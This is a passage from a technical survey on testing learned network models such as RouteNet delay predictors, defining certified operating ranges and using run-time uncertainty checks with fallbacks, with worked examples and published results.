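However, a search that finds no bad inputs is only weak evidence that none exist. In an example from *MetaEase*, a tool that searches for bad inputs to heuristics, hill climbing found no gap from any of four random starting points after 20 minutes on each. From a hand-picked starting point, it found a large gap in five minutes. The tool chooses its starting points by analysing the heuristic's source code, and it found gaps up to 44 times larger than those found from random starts. A neural network's code has no comparable branches to analyse, so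 for a delay predictor, the engineer could start from the worst cases in a random test, or from inputs on which the members of an ensemble disagree most.

Delay predictors are also harder to search for failures because every step needs a true delay from another simulation or testbed run. The search finds the size of a failure but not how often it happens, so it can only supplement the pass count.

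### Failure maps for a robot and a pedestrian detector

The clearest examples of the whole procedure come from outside networking. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) tested a small neural network that moves a simulated robot towards a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. They varied the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), its starting time (0 to 10 seconds) and the goal's position (0 to 50 inches).

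In 100,000 random tests, the robot succeeded 90.35% of the time, fell short of the goal in 4.18% of tests and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. It fell short only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or slower, and it collided only when the goal was at 38.47 inches or beyond. About 71% of the tests had a faster obstacle and a closer goal than these limits, and none of those failed. If the researchers had fixed the limits in advance, that many successes would have ruled out a failure rate above about 0.004%. Because the limits came from the same data, such a claim would need new tests.

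They then divided each axis into ten parts, which gave 1,000 cells with about 100 tests each. To predict the success rate under a new mix of conditions, they multiplied each cell's success rate by the share of the new mix in that cell and added up the results. For four new mixes, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the success rates in 100,000 further simulations. Finally, they capped the goal given to the network at 37.97 inches. Collisions fell to 0.007%, and successes rose to 95.19% because the robot now waited for the obstacle to pass.

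O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, applied the weighting to a ready-made pedestrian detector and 10,000 dashcam images. The nine candidate axes had too many combinations to test them all. They ranked the axes by how much information each gave about the errors, minus its overlap with axes already chosen, then kept the number of axes that best predicted errors on held-out images. This left three axes: image brightness, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and the type of scene. These formed 60 cells, and they assumed the detector would always fail in any cell without tests.

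For new mixes of daytime and night images, the predicted detection rate was within 2.5 points of the actual rate for pedestrians off the road and within 5 points for those in the road. The in-road predictions were all too low because the test images had only 484 pedestrians in the road and many cells were empty. On images from two other collections, recorded with different cameras, the predictions were off by about 10 points, too low for one collection and too high for the other. A prediction that is too high could lead to an unsafe system being put into service.

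A network operator can likewise weight results by expected use, count untested cells as failures and drop axes that have little effect on the error. The last result also suggests caution when moving a delay predictor to another vendor's routers, since this is similar to changing the camera.

Other parts of the robot study are harder to apply to networks. The study assumes that the axes include everything that affects the outcome, but network delay may depend on buffer settings or background traffic that nobody recorded. The study varied three numbers, whereas a network has a load on every link and a topology that isn't a number. Running 100,000 simulations at ten minutes each would also take almost two years on one processor.

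A delay predictor's input should not be capped. Capping a robot's goal position changes what the robot does, but capping the load value given to the predictor does not change the load on the link. If a link is at 95% load and the input is capped at 66%, the model would confidently underestimate the delay. The model's output should not be used when the input is outside its range.

### A worked example for a delay predictor

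In this example, which uses invented figures, an operator runs five regional networks of 8 to 20 routers, all with 10 Gb/s links and first-in, first-out queues. It wants a routing program to use a delay predictor. Because the operator has promised an average delay of at most 20 ms, it limits the predictor's error to 10%.

The test holds link speed and queue policy fixed and varies four quantities: network size, load on the busiest link, burst ratio and number of failed links. The burst ratio is the traffic in the busiest second divided by the five-minute average. A testbed of 20 routers provides the true delays, and a run passes only if the predicted delay for every flow is within 10% of the measured delay.

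In a pilot, the engineer runs 300 random tests with loads of 10–90%, burst ratios of 1 to 2 and up to two failed links. Ninety tests fail, nearly all of them with two failed links, a load above 75%, or a high peak load (the load multiplied by the burst ratio). The engineer then repeatedly halves the interval along ten lines through the test space, using six runs per line. These runs place the limit on peak load between 91% and 97%, so the engineer sets the limit at 90%.

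To confirm the draft range, the engineer draws cases within it from last year's traffic records and reproduces them on the testbed. The plan allows two attempts, so each may have only a 2.5% chance of passing a bad model, which raises the number of tests needed for a 1% claim from 299 to 368. In the first attempt, three runs fail, all at loads above 70%. The engineer lowers the load limit to 70% and draws 368 new cases, which all pass.

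Only about 5% of the records include a failed link, or 18 of the 368 cases. Eighteen passes rule out only a failure rate above about 15%, so the engineer adds 59 new runs with a failed link, and these pass too. The total is 1,155 runs, or eight days of testbed time at ten minutes each. The written statement is:

> On the operator's five regional networks (8–20 routers, 10 Gb/s links, first-in, first-out queues), this version of the model predicts each flow's five-minute average delay to within 10% of the delay measured on the testbed. This accuracy applies when the busiest link has a load of 10–70%, a burst ratio of at most 1.6 and a peak load of at most 90%, and no more than one link has failed. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of network states like those in last year's records would contain a flow whose predicted delay is off by more than 10%. With one failed link, fewer than 5% would.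 The statement does not cover jitter, loss, other networks, other router software or a retrained model.

The 1.6 limit on the burst ratio comes from the records, which contain almost no higher values. The model might work at a ratio of 1.8 and a load of 40%, but the confirmation runs did not test that combination. Even within the stated range, more passing runs could not fully establish that the model works on a live network, because a 20-router testbed cannot reproduce everything about one, such as traffic from other operators.

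### The input check in operation

The range is useful only if a program checks every input against it before the routing program uses the prediction. For each candidate configuration, the checking program calculates the load, burst ratio and peak load on the busiest link, counts the failed links, and confirms the versions of the model and the router software. If any of these is outside the range, the system discards the prediction and uses a fallback, such as a packet-level simulation or the current routing.

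The check must use the loads the candidate would cause, not the current loads. A network at 50% load is well inside the range, but a candidate that moves two large flows onto one link may take that link to 85%. A routing program tries many candidates, so it will often generate states that are rare in the records.

Separate limits on each axis are not enough. In the example, a load of 70% and a burst ratio of 1.6 are both allowed, but together they give a peak load of 112%, so in the busiest second more traffic arrives than the link can send, and the queue grows. The joint limit on peak load excludes this case, but only because the engineer knew to multiply the two numbers. With six axes, the corner where every value is in the top tenth of its range makes up one millionth of the test space, and 300 random tests will almost certainly miss it. Even if we consider only two axes at a time, with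 ten levels per axis, 300 random tests leave about 74 of the 1,500 possible pairs of levels untried.

Rare combinations occur in live systems. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, 2025) studied a cloud system that assigns virtual machines to servers using two learned models, one predicting processor use and the other how long a machine will run. Replaying three days of production records gave an estimate of how often servers would overload. A search over plausible combinations of requests and prediction errors found scenarios with up to four times that risk. Shuffling the order of the requests still left the risk at about 3.5 times the replay estimate, so the combination mattered more than the order. The individual requests were ordinary, and 46% of the harmful sequences closely matched sequences in the records, with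 arrival times shifted by less than 20 minutes. The models were decision trees rather than neural networks, but the problem does not depend on the type of model.

Link failures and high loads also tend to coincide more often than they would if they were independent, because a failed link's traffic moves to other links. Sampling each axis separately therefore produces too few of these cases. Drawing whole network states from the records, as in the example, keeps them at their natural frequency, though a year of records may contain only a handful.

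A stricter check is to find the cell that contains the live input and accept the prediction only if that cell holds enough passing tests, which is the pedestrian study's rule for empty cells. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar use of their cells, to warn a driver when the detector is likely to perform badly. With 368 tests and thousands of cells, though, most cells would be empty and the system would use its fallback most of the time. Using larger cells would reduce this but requires assuming that the error changes little within each one. Alternatively, the program can measure the distance from the live input to the nearest passing test, as in the distance scores described earlier. The engineer must then choose a threshold, ideally by running more tests at increasing distances.

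## What tests of network performance models have found

The best-documented tests of delay predictors concern RouteNet and its successors. The researchers varied the network, the traffic and the queue policy, and measured the error against true delays from a simulator. They usually report the mean relative error, although an operator would want a pass rate. The mean relative error is the gap between the predicted and true delay divided by the true delay, averaged over all flows.

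### Networks absent from the training data

RouteNet's error on an unseen 17-node network was under 3%, as noted in the first section. Suárez-Varela and colleagues also trained a fully connected neural network on the same 177,500 simulated samples, and its error on the same 40,000 test samples from the 17-node network was about 35%. A fully connected neural network has separate weights for each position in its input, so what it learns about one link does not carry over to a communication network where a different link occupies that position.

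Accuracy also depends on the predicted quantity. Rusek, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2019) trained RouteNet on networks of 14, 24 and 50 nodes and tested it on the same 17-node network. Its error was 2.5% for delay, 7.8% for jitter and 15.4% for packet loss. The loss error covers only flows that lost at least one packet. A queueing-theory model that treats every link as an independent queue had errors of 12.6% for delay, 72.0% for jitter and 55.6% for packet loss.

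Those test samples differ in traffic and routing, but they all come from one network, so they are weak evidence about new networks in general. Rusek and colleagues also plot the distribution of errors, from which an operator could read the share of flows whose error exceeds a given limit.

Rusek, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2019), in *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for network modeling and optimization*, tested an earlier version that included an uncertainty estimate. They trained it on the 14-node network alone and tested it on one with 24 nodes, where its R² was 0.97 for delay and 0.86 for jitter. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. Each prediction was the median of 50 runs with Monte Carlo dropout, and for some network states the researchers plotted the range that contained 95% of the runs.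 They did not report how often the true delay fell inside that range.

A model that predicts well on typical inputs may still lead a routing program to choose poor routings. The *RouteNet* paper tested this on the 14-node network with 600 traffic scenarios. In each scenario, a program used RouteNet to choose among 450 candidate routings, first limiting loss and jitter and then minimising delay. The chosen routings performed practically as well as those chosen with the simulator. However, the network was in the training data, and every candidate was a variation on shortest-path routing. A search over more unusual routings would be a harder test.

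### Larger networks

Large networks tend to have faster links and longer routes, so link speeds and total delays can fall outside the training range even if the model accepts a graph of any size. The two successors to RouteNet avoid this problem in different ways.

*RouteNet-Erlang* (Ferriol-Galmés, Rusek and colleagues, 2022) represents each link speed as a reference speed times a scale factor. In training, a 1 Gb/s link appears sometimes as 1 × 1 Gb/s and sometimes as 10 × 100 Mb/s. The model can then represent a 10 Gb/s link as 10 × 1 Gb/s, a new pair in which each number is within its training range.

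Ferriol-Galmés, Paillisse and colleagues (2022), in *RouteNet-Fermi*, replace the link speed in the input with the link's load, which is the traffic on the link divided by its speed. The model then predicts how many bits are waiting ahead of a flow's packets at each link, instead of predicting the delay directly. The delay at one link is

d = Q / C + P / C

where Q is the predicted number of waiting bits, P is the average packet size in bits and C is the link speed. A queue of 20,000 bits takes 20 microseconds to clear at 1 Gb/s and 2 microseconds at 10 Gb/s, so one prediction of Q serves both links. Adding up the links on the route gives the flow's delay.

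| Model | Nodes in training networks | Nodes in test networks | Average delay error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteNet | 14 and 50 | 17 | under 3% |
| RouteNet-Erlang | 25–50 | 50–99 | 4.5% |
| RouteNet-Erlang | 25–50 | up to 300 | levels off at about 10% |
| RouteNet-Fermi | 5–10 | 50–300 | 6.2% |
| RouteNet-Fermi | 5–10 | 300 | about 8% |

RouteNet-Fermi's result is more impressive because its largest test networks had 30 times as many nodes as its largest training networks. Both design changes contributed. When the model kept the queue-based output but used link speed instead of load, its error was 17.6%. The model also needed surprisingly little data, with an average error of 11% after training on 25 samples instead of 10,000.

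An operator who accepted an average error of 5% would probably have to limit RouteNet-Erlang to networks of up to about 100 nodes. For a 10% limit, neither paper clearly shows the maximum size, because the tests stop at 300 nodes. They went no further because the simulator took around eight hours for a single 300-node network. All the large networks also came from one generator, with settings based on real topologies, so the tests measure the effect of size better than the effect of unusual structure.

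Suárez-Varela and colleagues got a similar result with a model that sets transmission power in radio networks. They trained it on 1,000 samples with 50 links, and it roughly matched a near-optimal algorithm on networks of up to 400 links.

### Traffic types, queue policies and load

The RouteNet-Fermi paper tests its model on six kinds of simulated traffic. In the autocorrelated kind, a long gap between packets tends to follow another long gap. The modulated kind also has a packet rate that drifts up and down, which makes bursts heavier.

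| Traffic | Queueing theory, delay error | RouteNet-Fermi, delay error | RouteNet-Fermi, jitter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Poisson) | 12.6% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Constant rate | 22.4% | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| On–off | 23.1% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Autocorrelated | 21.1% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Modulated | 68.1% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| All five mixed | 35.1% | 4.7% | 9.8% |

The neural predictor is much more accurate than queueing theory here, and the advantage is largest for the burstiest traffic. But Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues state that it cannot generalise to kinds of traffic absent from training, and they do not measure how large its error is on such traffic. The model also takes each flow's traffic parameters as input, such as the lengths of its on and off periods. These are known exactly in simulation, but an operator would have to estimate them from measurements.

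Both papers also mix four queue policies at random: first-in, first-out; strict priority; and two that divide a link's capacity among queues by weight. They use random traffic and test on the unseen 17-node network at three load levels. At the highest level, the network loses about 3% of packets.

| Load | RouteNet-Erlang, delay | RouteNet-Fermi, delay | RouteNet-Erlang, jitter | RouteNet-Fermi, jitter |
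|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Medium | 2.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| High | 3.3% | 7.3% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

RouteNet-Fermi's delay error is nine times as large at high load as at low load. At high load, it is also more than twice that of the older RouteNet-Erlang. The comparison seems fair, because both papers report identical errors for the queueing-theory baseline, which suggests they share test data. An operator who switched to RouteNet-Fermi for its better scaling might therefore lose accuracy during congestion. The same pattern fits results on three simulated data-centre networks, where only about 0.3% of packets were lost and RouteNet-Fermi's error was below 0.7%.

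### Link failures and changed topologies

A link failure changes both the topology and the routing. To measure the effect, the RouteNet-Fermi paper removes links from a network one at a time until no alternative routes remain, and tests three simpler neural networks on the resulting cases.

| Model | Known routings | New routings | Link failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 12% | 1,150% | 125% |
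| Recurrent network, which reads each route link by link | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| Graph neural network of routers and links | 3% | 50% | 82% |

The third model is the basic graph neural network from the first section, without RouteNet's representation of flows. Its error on known routings is 3%, which would look excellent in a test that never changed the routes. It cannot compute which flows share a link after the routes change, because its graph does not include the flows' paths.

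The paper gives no comparable failure result for RouteNet-Fermi itself. Its accuracy on unseen topologies suggests that it would do much better than these three, but accuracy on an intact 17-node network does not show how it would perform on a damaged one, where traffic has crowded onto the surviving links. The original RouteNet paper includes failures in a routing experiment on the 14-node network, where routings chosen with RouteNet had lower delays than those from traditional methods. That experiment started from light traffic and measured the resulting delay, not the prediction error.

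*Toward Composable Network Digital Twins* (Ding, Flynn and colleagues, 2026) addresses topology changes by splitting the network into small pieces. Each piece has three to eight nodes and one of five shapes, such as a ring or a star, and the authors train one graph neural network per shape. To predict a route's delay, their program predicts the delay in each piece the route crosses and adds the results. Another small neural network then corrects the sum for interactions between pieces. When part of the network changes, the operator can rearrange existing pieces without retraining.

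The comparison model was a single graph neural network trained on the whole topology. The table gives R² before a local change to the topology, after the change without retraining, and after retraining on 1,000 samples from the changed network.

| Source of the true delays | Model | Before | After, not retrained | After, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M/M/1 formula | Pieces | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
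| M/M/1 formula | Whole network | 0.996 | −1.064 | 0.952 |
| Formula for variable traffic | Pieces | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Formula for variable traffic | Whole network | 0.978 | 0.039 | 0.952 |
| Network calculus | Pieces | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Network calculus | Whole network | 0.983 | −0.626 | 0.963 |

The whole-network model was slightly better before the topology changed. Afterwards, under the M/M/1 formula, its squared error was about twice that of always predicting the average delay. An operator who tested only on the original topology would have chosen the wrong model.

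The size of this gap probably does not apply to RouteNet, because the whole-network model averages the states of all nodes before predicting, whereas RouteNet follows each flow along its links. The delays in the table also come from formulas, and the five shapes could still represent every change. Both approaches did well on data from a packet-level simulator. For networks of unseen size, R² was 0.977 for the pieces with the correction, 0.976 for the pieces without it, and 0.951 for the whole-network model.

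Tests of traffic-engineering models show both the benefit and the limits of taking the topology as input. *Geminet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that splits each traffic demand over several paths to keep the load on the busiest link as low as possible. The paper compares it with HARP, another model designed for changing topologies, and with DOTE, which assumes a fixed topology and shifts traffic from failed paths to the surviving ones. Under random link failures on a 22-node network, Geminet and HARP performed about equally well, and both did better than DOTE. But both became noticeably worse when they were trained on that network and run on a 197-node network and a data-centre network. Training on the large network and testing on the small one also reduced performance.

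### Simulators and real routers

Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues also tested RouteNet-Fermi on hardware. They built a testbed with eight routers, two switches and four servers, and measured 1,000 configurations of at most eight nodes. After training on 800 of these, the model had a delay error of 11.0% on the other 200, compared with 4.7% for mixed traffic in the simulator.

In both cases, the training and test data came from the same source, so the rise to 11% does not measure how a model trained on simulations performs on real routers. The rise may come from effects in real devices that are hard to predict, or from the small training set. A model moved from simulator to hardware would probably do worse, because it would also face a distribution shift.

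A third experiment used packet timings recorded on a real internet link and traffic volumes from public datasets. The model's error was 5.7% on four topologies after additional training on 200 samples from one of them. The delays came from the simulator, so the experiment tested the model on realistic traffic but not on real equipment.

*RouteNet-Gauss* trains a model on testbed measurements and reports prediction error up to 95% lower than that of packet-level simulation. A neural predictor trained on that simulator would probably inherit its error, so the gap indirectly indicates how much accuracy might be lost by training on simulated data. *RouteNet-Gauss* also reports accurate predictions on networks up to ten times larger than those in its training data, which matters because testbeds are small.

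More hardware data would make direct tests easier. The task in the 2023 Graph Neural Networking Challenge, a public competition, was to build a digital twin from real network data. *Improving the Real-Data Driven Network Evaluation Model for Digital Twin Networks* (2024) refers to the competition's dataset. The most useful experiment for an operator would be to train one model on simulations and another on testbed data, then compare them on the same devices.

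### Forecast traffic

In the RouteNet tests, the model receives the same traffic description that the simulator used. An operator planning tomorrow's routing has only a forecast, and near full load a small error in the forecast can matter more than the model's own error. If the forecast is 5% too low and the delay model is perfect, the predicted delay in an M/M/1 queue is 5% too low at a true load of 50%, 17% too low at 80% and 31% too low at 90%. With the same forecast, a model with a certified error of 3% could still underestimate delay by about 30% at 90% load.

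Liu and colleagues tested Geminet, a trained traffic engineering model, on exact and forecast traffic. With exact traffic on a 22-node network whose nodes, links and capacities change over time, Geminet loaded the busiest link on average 12% more than the optimal routing did, and 28% more at the 99th percentile. For the forecast tests, they predicted each set of demands from the previous 12, using either a plain average or linear regression. Geminet computed its routing from the forecast, but during training they scored that routing on the traffic that actually arrived.

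Geminet and HARP were both more robust to forecasting errors than Gurobi, a conventional solver that finds the best routing assuming the forecast is correct. The two neural networks are scored on actual traffic during training, which presumably teaches them to avoid routings that work only if the forecast is exact.

Geminet had a lower average and median link load than HARP, but its worst cases were worse when the forecast was a plain average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Geminet adjusting whole links instead of individual paths. Suppose two demands on a link are forecast at 50 Mb/s each. If 60 and 40 Mb/s arrive, the errors cancel, but if 60 Mb/s arrives for both, the total is 20% above the forecast. Errors are likely to add up like this during a general surge in traffic, when the operator most needs good routing.

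The ranking of the models also depended on whether link capacities changed. DOTE and a similar model, FIGRET, compute routing directly from past traffic without forecasting future traffic. On a data-centre network with fixed link capacities, they did better than Geminet and HARP, but their performance dropped sharply when the capacities changed. Testing uncertain traffic and changing capacities separately would have missed this interaction, because changing capacities hurt some of the models that handled uncertain traffic best.

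RedTE, which acts on measurements from the previous time step, did worse than expected even on the fixed topology. Liu and colleagues suggest that the traffic changed too much between samples, though they add that better training might improve the model. If the traffic changes were the cause, tests of a model's operating range should vary the age of the measurements as a separate factor.

### Link speed and the number of senders

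*An experimental study of the learnability of congestion control* (Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, 2014) examined how well learned congestion-control protocols can work when the network does not match their design assumptions. The protocols tolerated wrong assumptions about link speed but needed precise ones about the number of senders sharing the link.

One plausible explanation is that a sender can estimate a link's speed from how quickly acknowledgements return, but cannot directly count the senders competing with it. The result suggests that an engineer could allow a wide operating range for one network condition with little loss of performance but would have to keep the range for another narrow. The only way to tell which is to vary the conditions separately. A delay predictor may well have different sensitivities, since it does not adjust its behaviour as packets arrive.

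Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) write in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* that learning-based congestion control is in its early days and that deployable solutions need substantial further research.

### Untested conditions and missing certificates

These studies cover network size and traffic type best. They cover failures much less, mostly in tests of other models or of the resulting routing, and equipment hardly at all. Huawei made all the routers and switches in the RouteNet-Fermi testbed, so the results cannot show whether the model would work with another manufacturer's buffers and schedulers.

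The tests also leave out severe overloads. Ding and colleagues stop at a link load of 90% because delays become numerically unstable near 100%, and the RouteNet-Fermi tests stop at an average packet loss of about 3%. These limits are sensible for comparing models, but delay in an M/M/1 queue doubles between 90% and 95% load, and RouteNet-Fermi's error was already rising quickly at the top of its tested range.

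None of these studies states a certified range like the one in the previous section's worked example. The *RouteNet* paper comes closest, stating that predictions should be accurate for topologies with a similar number of nodes and similar connectivity, routings with similar patterns, and similar traffic intensities. A program cannot check "similar", so an operator would have to define each condition numerically and test it.

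Some of the data needed to set a safe operating range may already exist. RouteNet-Fermi's test on larger networks used 1,000 samples. If each sample were an independent network and every one met a set error limit, the test would support a claim that fewer than 0.3% of such networks fail. The average error was 6.2%, so a rule that every flow must be within 10% would probably reject many of the networks, but a looser limit or a smaller maximum network size might work. The claim would cover only simulated networks from the generator used in the test.

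The RouteNet-Fermi paper states that a predicted delay always lies between the delay with empty queues and the delay with every queue full. On a route over five 10 Gb/s links, each with a 50-megabit buffer, the predicted queueing delay could then be anywhere from 0 to 25 ms. This limit rules out absurd predictions, but it would still allow a prediction of 1 ms for a flow that waits 24 ms. The paper also describes a linear output layer for the queue prediction, which does not enforce the limit by itself, so an operator should add a check that does.

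## Experiments on detecting unreliable predictions and falling back

In operation, the true delay is available only after the decision, if at all, so a program can't use it to identify wrong predictions as an engineer can during a test. The program has to judge each prediction by other evidence and switch to a fallback when that evidence suggests the prediction is unreliable. It can check whether the inputs fall within a tested range, but the experiments below use uncertainty estimates, which can also react to conditions for which nobody has set a limit.

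### The parts of a run-time check

A run-time check needs a signal, a threshold, a persistence rule and a fallback. The signal is a number produced with each prediction, such as the disagreement in an ensemble. The system treats a prediction as unreliable when the signal exceeds the threshold. The persistence rule prevents a single odd reading from triggering the fallback, for example by requiring three high readings in a row.

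If a healthy system gives a false alarm on 5% of readings and the readings are independent, the chance that three given readings are all false alarms is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Successive readings usually share data, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller. Waiting for three alarms in a row also means that the system acts on two suspicious predictions before it switches to the fallback. That is acceptable for a controller that decides every few seconds, but not for a program that makes one large routing change a day.

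How to set the threshold depends on the signal. If the signal is in milliseconds, engineers can start from the largest tolerable error. A distance score has no such unit, so engineers often set the threshold at a percentile of the distances in the training data. A threshold at the 90th percentile therefore flags a tenth of the training inputs.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which concerns electricity networks, sets its fallback threshold using critical cases, which are held-out cases where the learned controller does much worse than a reference policy. Only a chosen share of these cases may fall below the threshold and so miss the fallback. With 200 critical cases and a 5% allowance, about 190 would go to the fallback. This limits missed cases in the held-out data but not false alarms. If the model is confident in many of the critical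 cases, the threshold has to be so low that most ordinary cases go to the fallback too.

### Three warning signals for a video controller

The most informative experiment on a network controller is in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) added run-time checks to Pensieve, the video controller described earlier. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that picks the resolution based on how much video is waiting in the player. Each session's score was the sum of its segments' bitrates minus penalties for stalls and bitrate changes.

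They compared three signals:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** At each decision, the program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data, then judges whether a series of the latest pairs is familiar. Three unfamiliar results in a row trigger the fallback.
- **Disagreement between agents.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting weights, each give a probability for every resolution. The program drops the two copies furthest from the average and measures how far the other three differ.
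- **Disagreement between value estimates.** Five networks estimate the total future score that one Pensieve agent can expect from the current state. The program again drops two and measures the spread of the rest.

For both kinds of disagreement, the system switches when the variance of the signal over the last five decisions repeatedly exceeds a threshold. This rule detects fluctuating disagreement, so it could miss disagreement that is large but steady. For synthetic data, the unfamiliar-input detector needed 30 pairs, which span 39 segments, or about two and a half minutes of video, so it would react slowly to a sudden change.

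The researchers used six datasets of network throughput. One was recorded on a 3G network in Norway and another on a 4G network in Belgium. The other four were synthetic, with each value drawn independently from a fixed distribution (two gamma, one logistic and one exponential). Training on one dataset and testing on a different one gives 30 mismatched pairs.

A detector that always switched to the fallback would look safe in the mismatched pairs but lose Pensieve's advantage in the others. For each training dataset, Rotman and colleagues therefore set the thresholds of the two disagreement detectors so that video quality in familiar conditions matched that of the unfamiliar-input detector. Differences in video quality in unfamiliar conditions then reflected the signals and not how cautious each threshold was.

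When the training and test data came from the same dataset, Pensieve beat Buffer-Based on all six datasets. The versions with detectors scored in between because they sometimes fell back unnecessarily. When the training and test datasets differed, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing resolutions at random. To compare results across dataset pairs, the researchers rescaled the scores so that random choice got 0 and Buffer-Based got 1.

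All three detectors improved Pensieve's worst, mean and median scores on the mismatched pairs. Unfamiliar-input detection was the safest, with the best worst-case and mean scores. Value disagreement had the highest best-case score, since it could stay with Pensieve on unfamiliar inputs that Pensieve handled well. Agent disagreement had a lower mean than random choice, although its median was slightly higher than those of the other two. A few very bad pairs, which a safety mechanism is meant to prevent, must have pulled the mean down.

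Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five agents had each learned a different good policy. The agents then disagreed even in familiar conditions, so calibration had to set a high threshold, and the detector missed real trouble. The value networks all assessed the same agent and did not have this problem. Amir and colleagues, in the verification work on Aurora described earlier, removed failing controllers by assuming that good ones give similar outputs. That assumption held for Aurora but apparently not for Pensieve.

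An ensemble of delay predictors should behave more like the value networks, because a flow has one true average delay and two good predictors must give similar estimates of it. The main risk is that the members give similar estimates that are wrong.

The evidence on the two better signals is limited. Only two of the 30 pairs consisted entirely of real recordings, and independent draws lack the slow changes of a real radio link. The study also tested only one controller, one video and one fallback, and describes its findings as preliminary. Unfamiliar-input detection was the fastest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each agent. All three signals took 4 ms or less per decision.

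### Three computer systems and three estimators

Gohil and colleagues at MIT and Google tested the same design on servers, a computing cluster and storage drives. None of these is a communication network, but the study shows how practical limits determine the choice of signal.

The server task was to predict how much memory bandwidth a planned server would use. Six kinds of model, trained on 1.2 million measurements from four server types in Google's data centres, had errors of 6.6–8.5% on those types and 56–94% on a fifth type that was not in the training data. The neural network had the largest error on the new type, 94%, up from 7% on the original four. A linear model's error also rose, from 8.5% to 73%, so using a simpler model did not prevent the problem.

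The Bayesian neural network described earlier also failed on the new type, but its uncertainty estimate rose from 1.2 to 15.6 GB/s. A designer with a threshold of, say, 5 GB/s would have rejected the predictions and run a simulator instead.

In the cluster task, a learned scheduler called Sinan decided every second how much processor time to give each part of a social-network application. The researchers raised the load by 50 users every two minutes. Up to 150 users, the range of the training data, requests almost never missed their time limit. Beyond that, the share of requests that missed it rose to 5% at 200 users and over 22% at 450. More requests missed the limit because the application behaved differently with more users, returning more posts per request.

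The fallback rule added processor time when utilisation was above 60% and removed it below 40%. Using a conformal interval to decide when to fall back, the combined system had 2–11% fewer violations than Sinan alone, with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced violations by 4–16%, but it would have had to replace Sinan's model, which the researchers treated as fixed. It also used 760 MB of memory, while conformal prediction needed kilobytes.

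The storage task was to predict whether a drive would answer a request slowly. When the input was far from the training data, the system sent the request to two drives and used whichever answered first. This cut the delay at the 99.9th percentile by 56% with Euclidean distance and by 57% with Mahalanobis distance. Euclidean distance required far fewer duplicate requests, because it flagged only 5% of requests while Mahalanobis distance flagged 17%.

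| Task | Time per decision | Signal chosen | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server design | Minutes | Bayesian neural network | Simulator or engineer, only when needed |
| Cluster scheduling | Milliseconds | Conformal interval | Simple rule, computed alongside every prediction |
| Storage requests | Microseconds | Distance from training data | Send the request to both drives |

No signal suited all three tasks. In the storage task, even a single-pass version of the Bayesian network took 238 microseconds, more than twice as long as a typical request, and conformal prediction was also too slow. The distance signal met the time limit, but its warnings were less reliable on the cluster.

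An operator planning next month's routing has time to run an ensemble and a packet-level simulator, but a router that must act within a millisecond probably does not. The router's fallback has to be ready before the detector flags a prediction as unreliable.

### Applications and attacks absent from training

Networks also use classifiers, for instance to identify the application behind an encrypted flow. A classifier trained on 200 applications assigns every flow to one of them, even when the flow comes from a newly released application. Open-set recognition is the task of marking such flows as unknown.

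Yang and Rossi (2022), in *Quality Monitoring and Assessment of Deployed Deep Learning Models for Network AIOps*, tested ways to detect flows from applications that a classifier wasn't trained on. At Huawei, they trained a classifier on the 200 most common applications and added 37,000 flows from 635 others. The best detector, which Yang had developed earlier with colleagues, calculates how much a new input would change the classifier's last layer if training continued on it. It was clearly more accurate than a threshold on the highest class probability, and both could check more than 100,000 flows per second. Methods that compare each flow with clusters of known flows managed about 100 per second, so on a busy link they could check only one flow in a thousand. The dataset is Huawei's own, which makes the result hard for others to reproduce.

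The same paper proposes watching the detector's output over time to find out when a model has aged. If a share a of flows is unknown and the detector outputs 1 for these and 0 for the rest, the average output is a. The skewness, a measure of how lopsided the outputs are, is

√((1 − a)/a) − √(a/(1 − a))

With one unknown flow in 10,000, the average is 0.0001, which is easy to overlook, but the skewness is about 100. Yang and Rossi therefore recommend skewness as an early warning. But this calculation assumes a detector with no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of known flows has a skewness of about 10 whether or not there are unknown flows, and with one unknown flow in 10,000, about 99% of its alarms are false.

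Intrusion detectors can also make unreliable predictions on new kinds of attack. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023) removed the three, six or eight rarest classes from the training data, which came from a dataset of normal traffic and nine attack types. They then measured how well each model's uncertainty separated known from unknown traffic. Their score covers only false-alarm rates up to 20%, and is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.1 for random guessing.

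| Model | 3 unknown classes | 6 unknown classes | 8 unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bayesian network with distance correction | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Energy-based classifier, designed for unknown attacks | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

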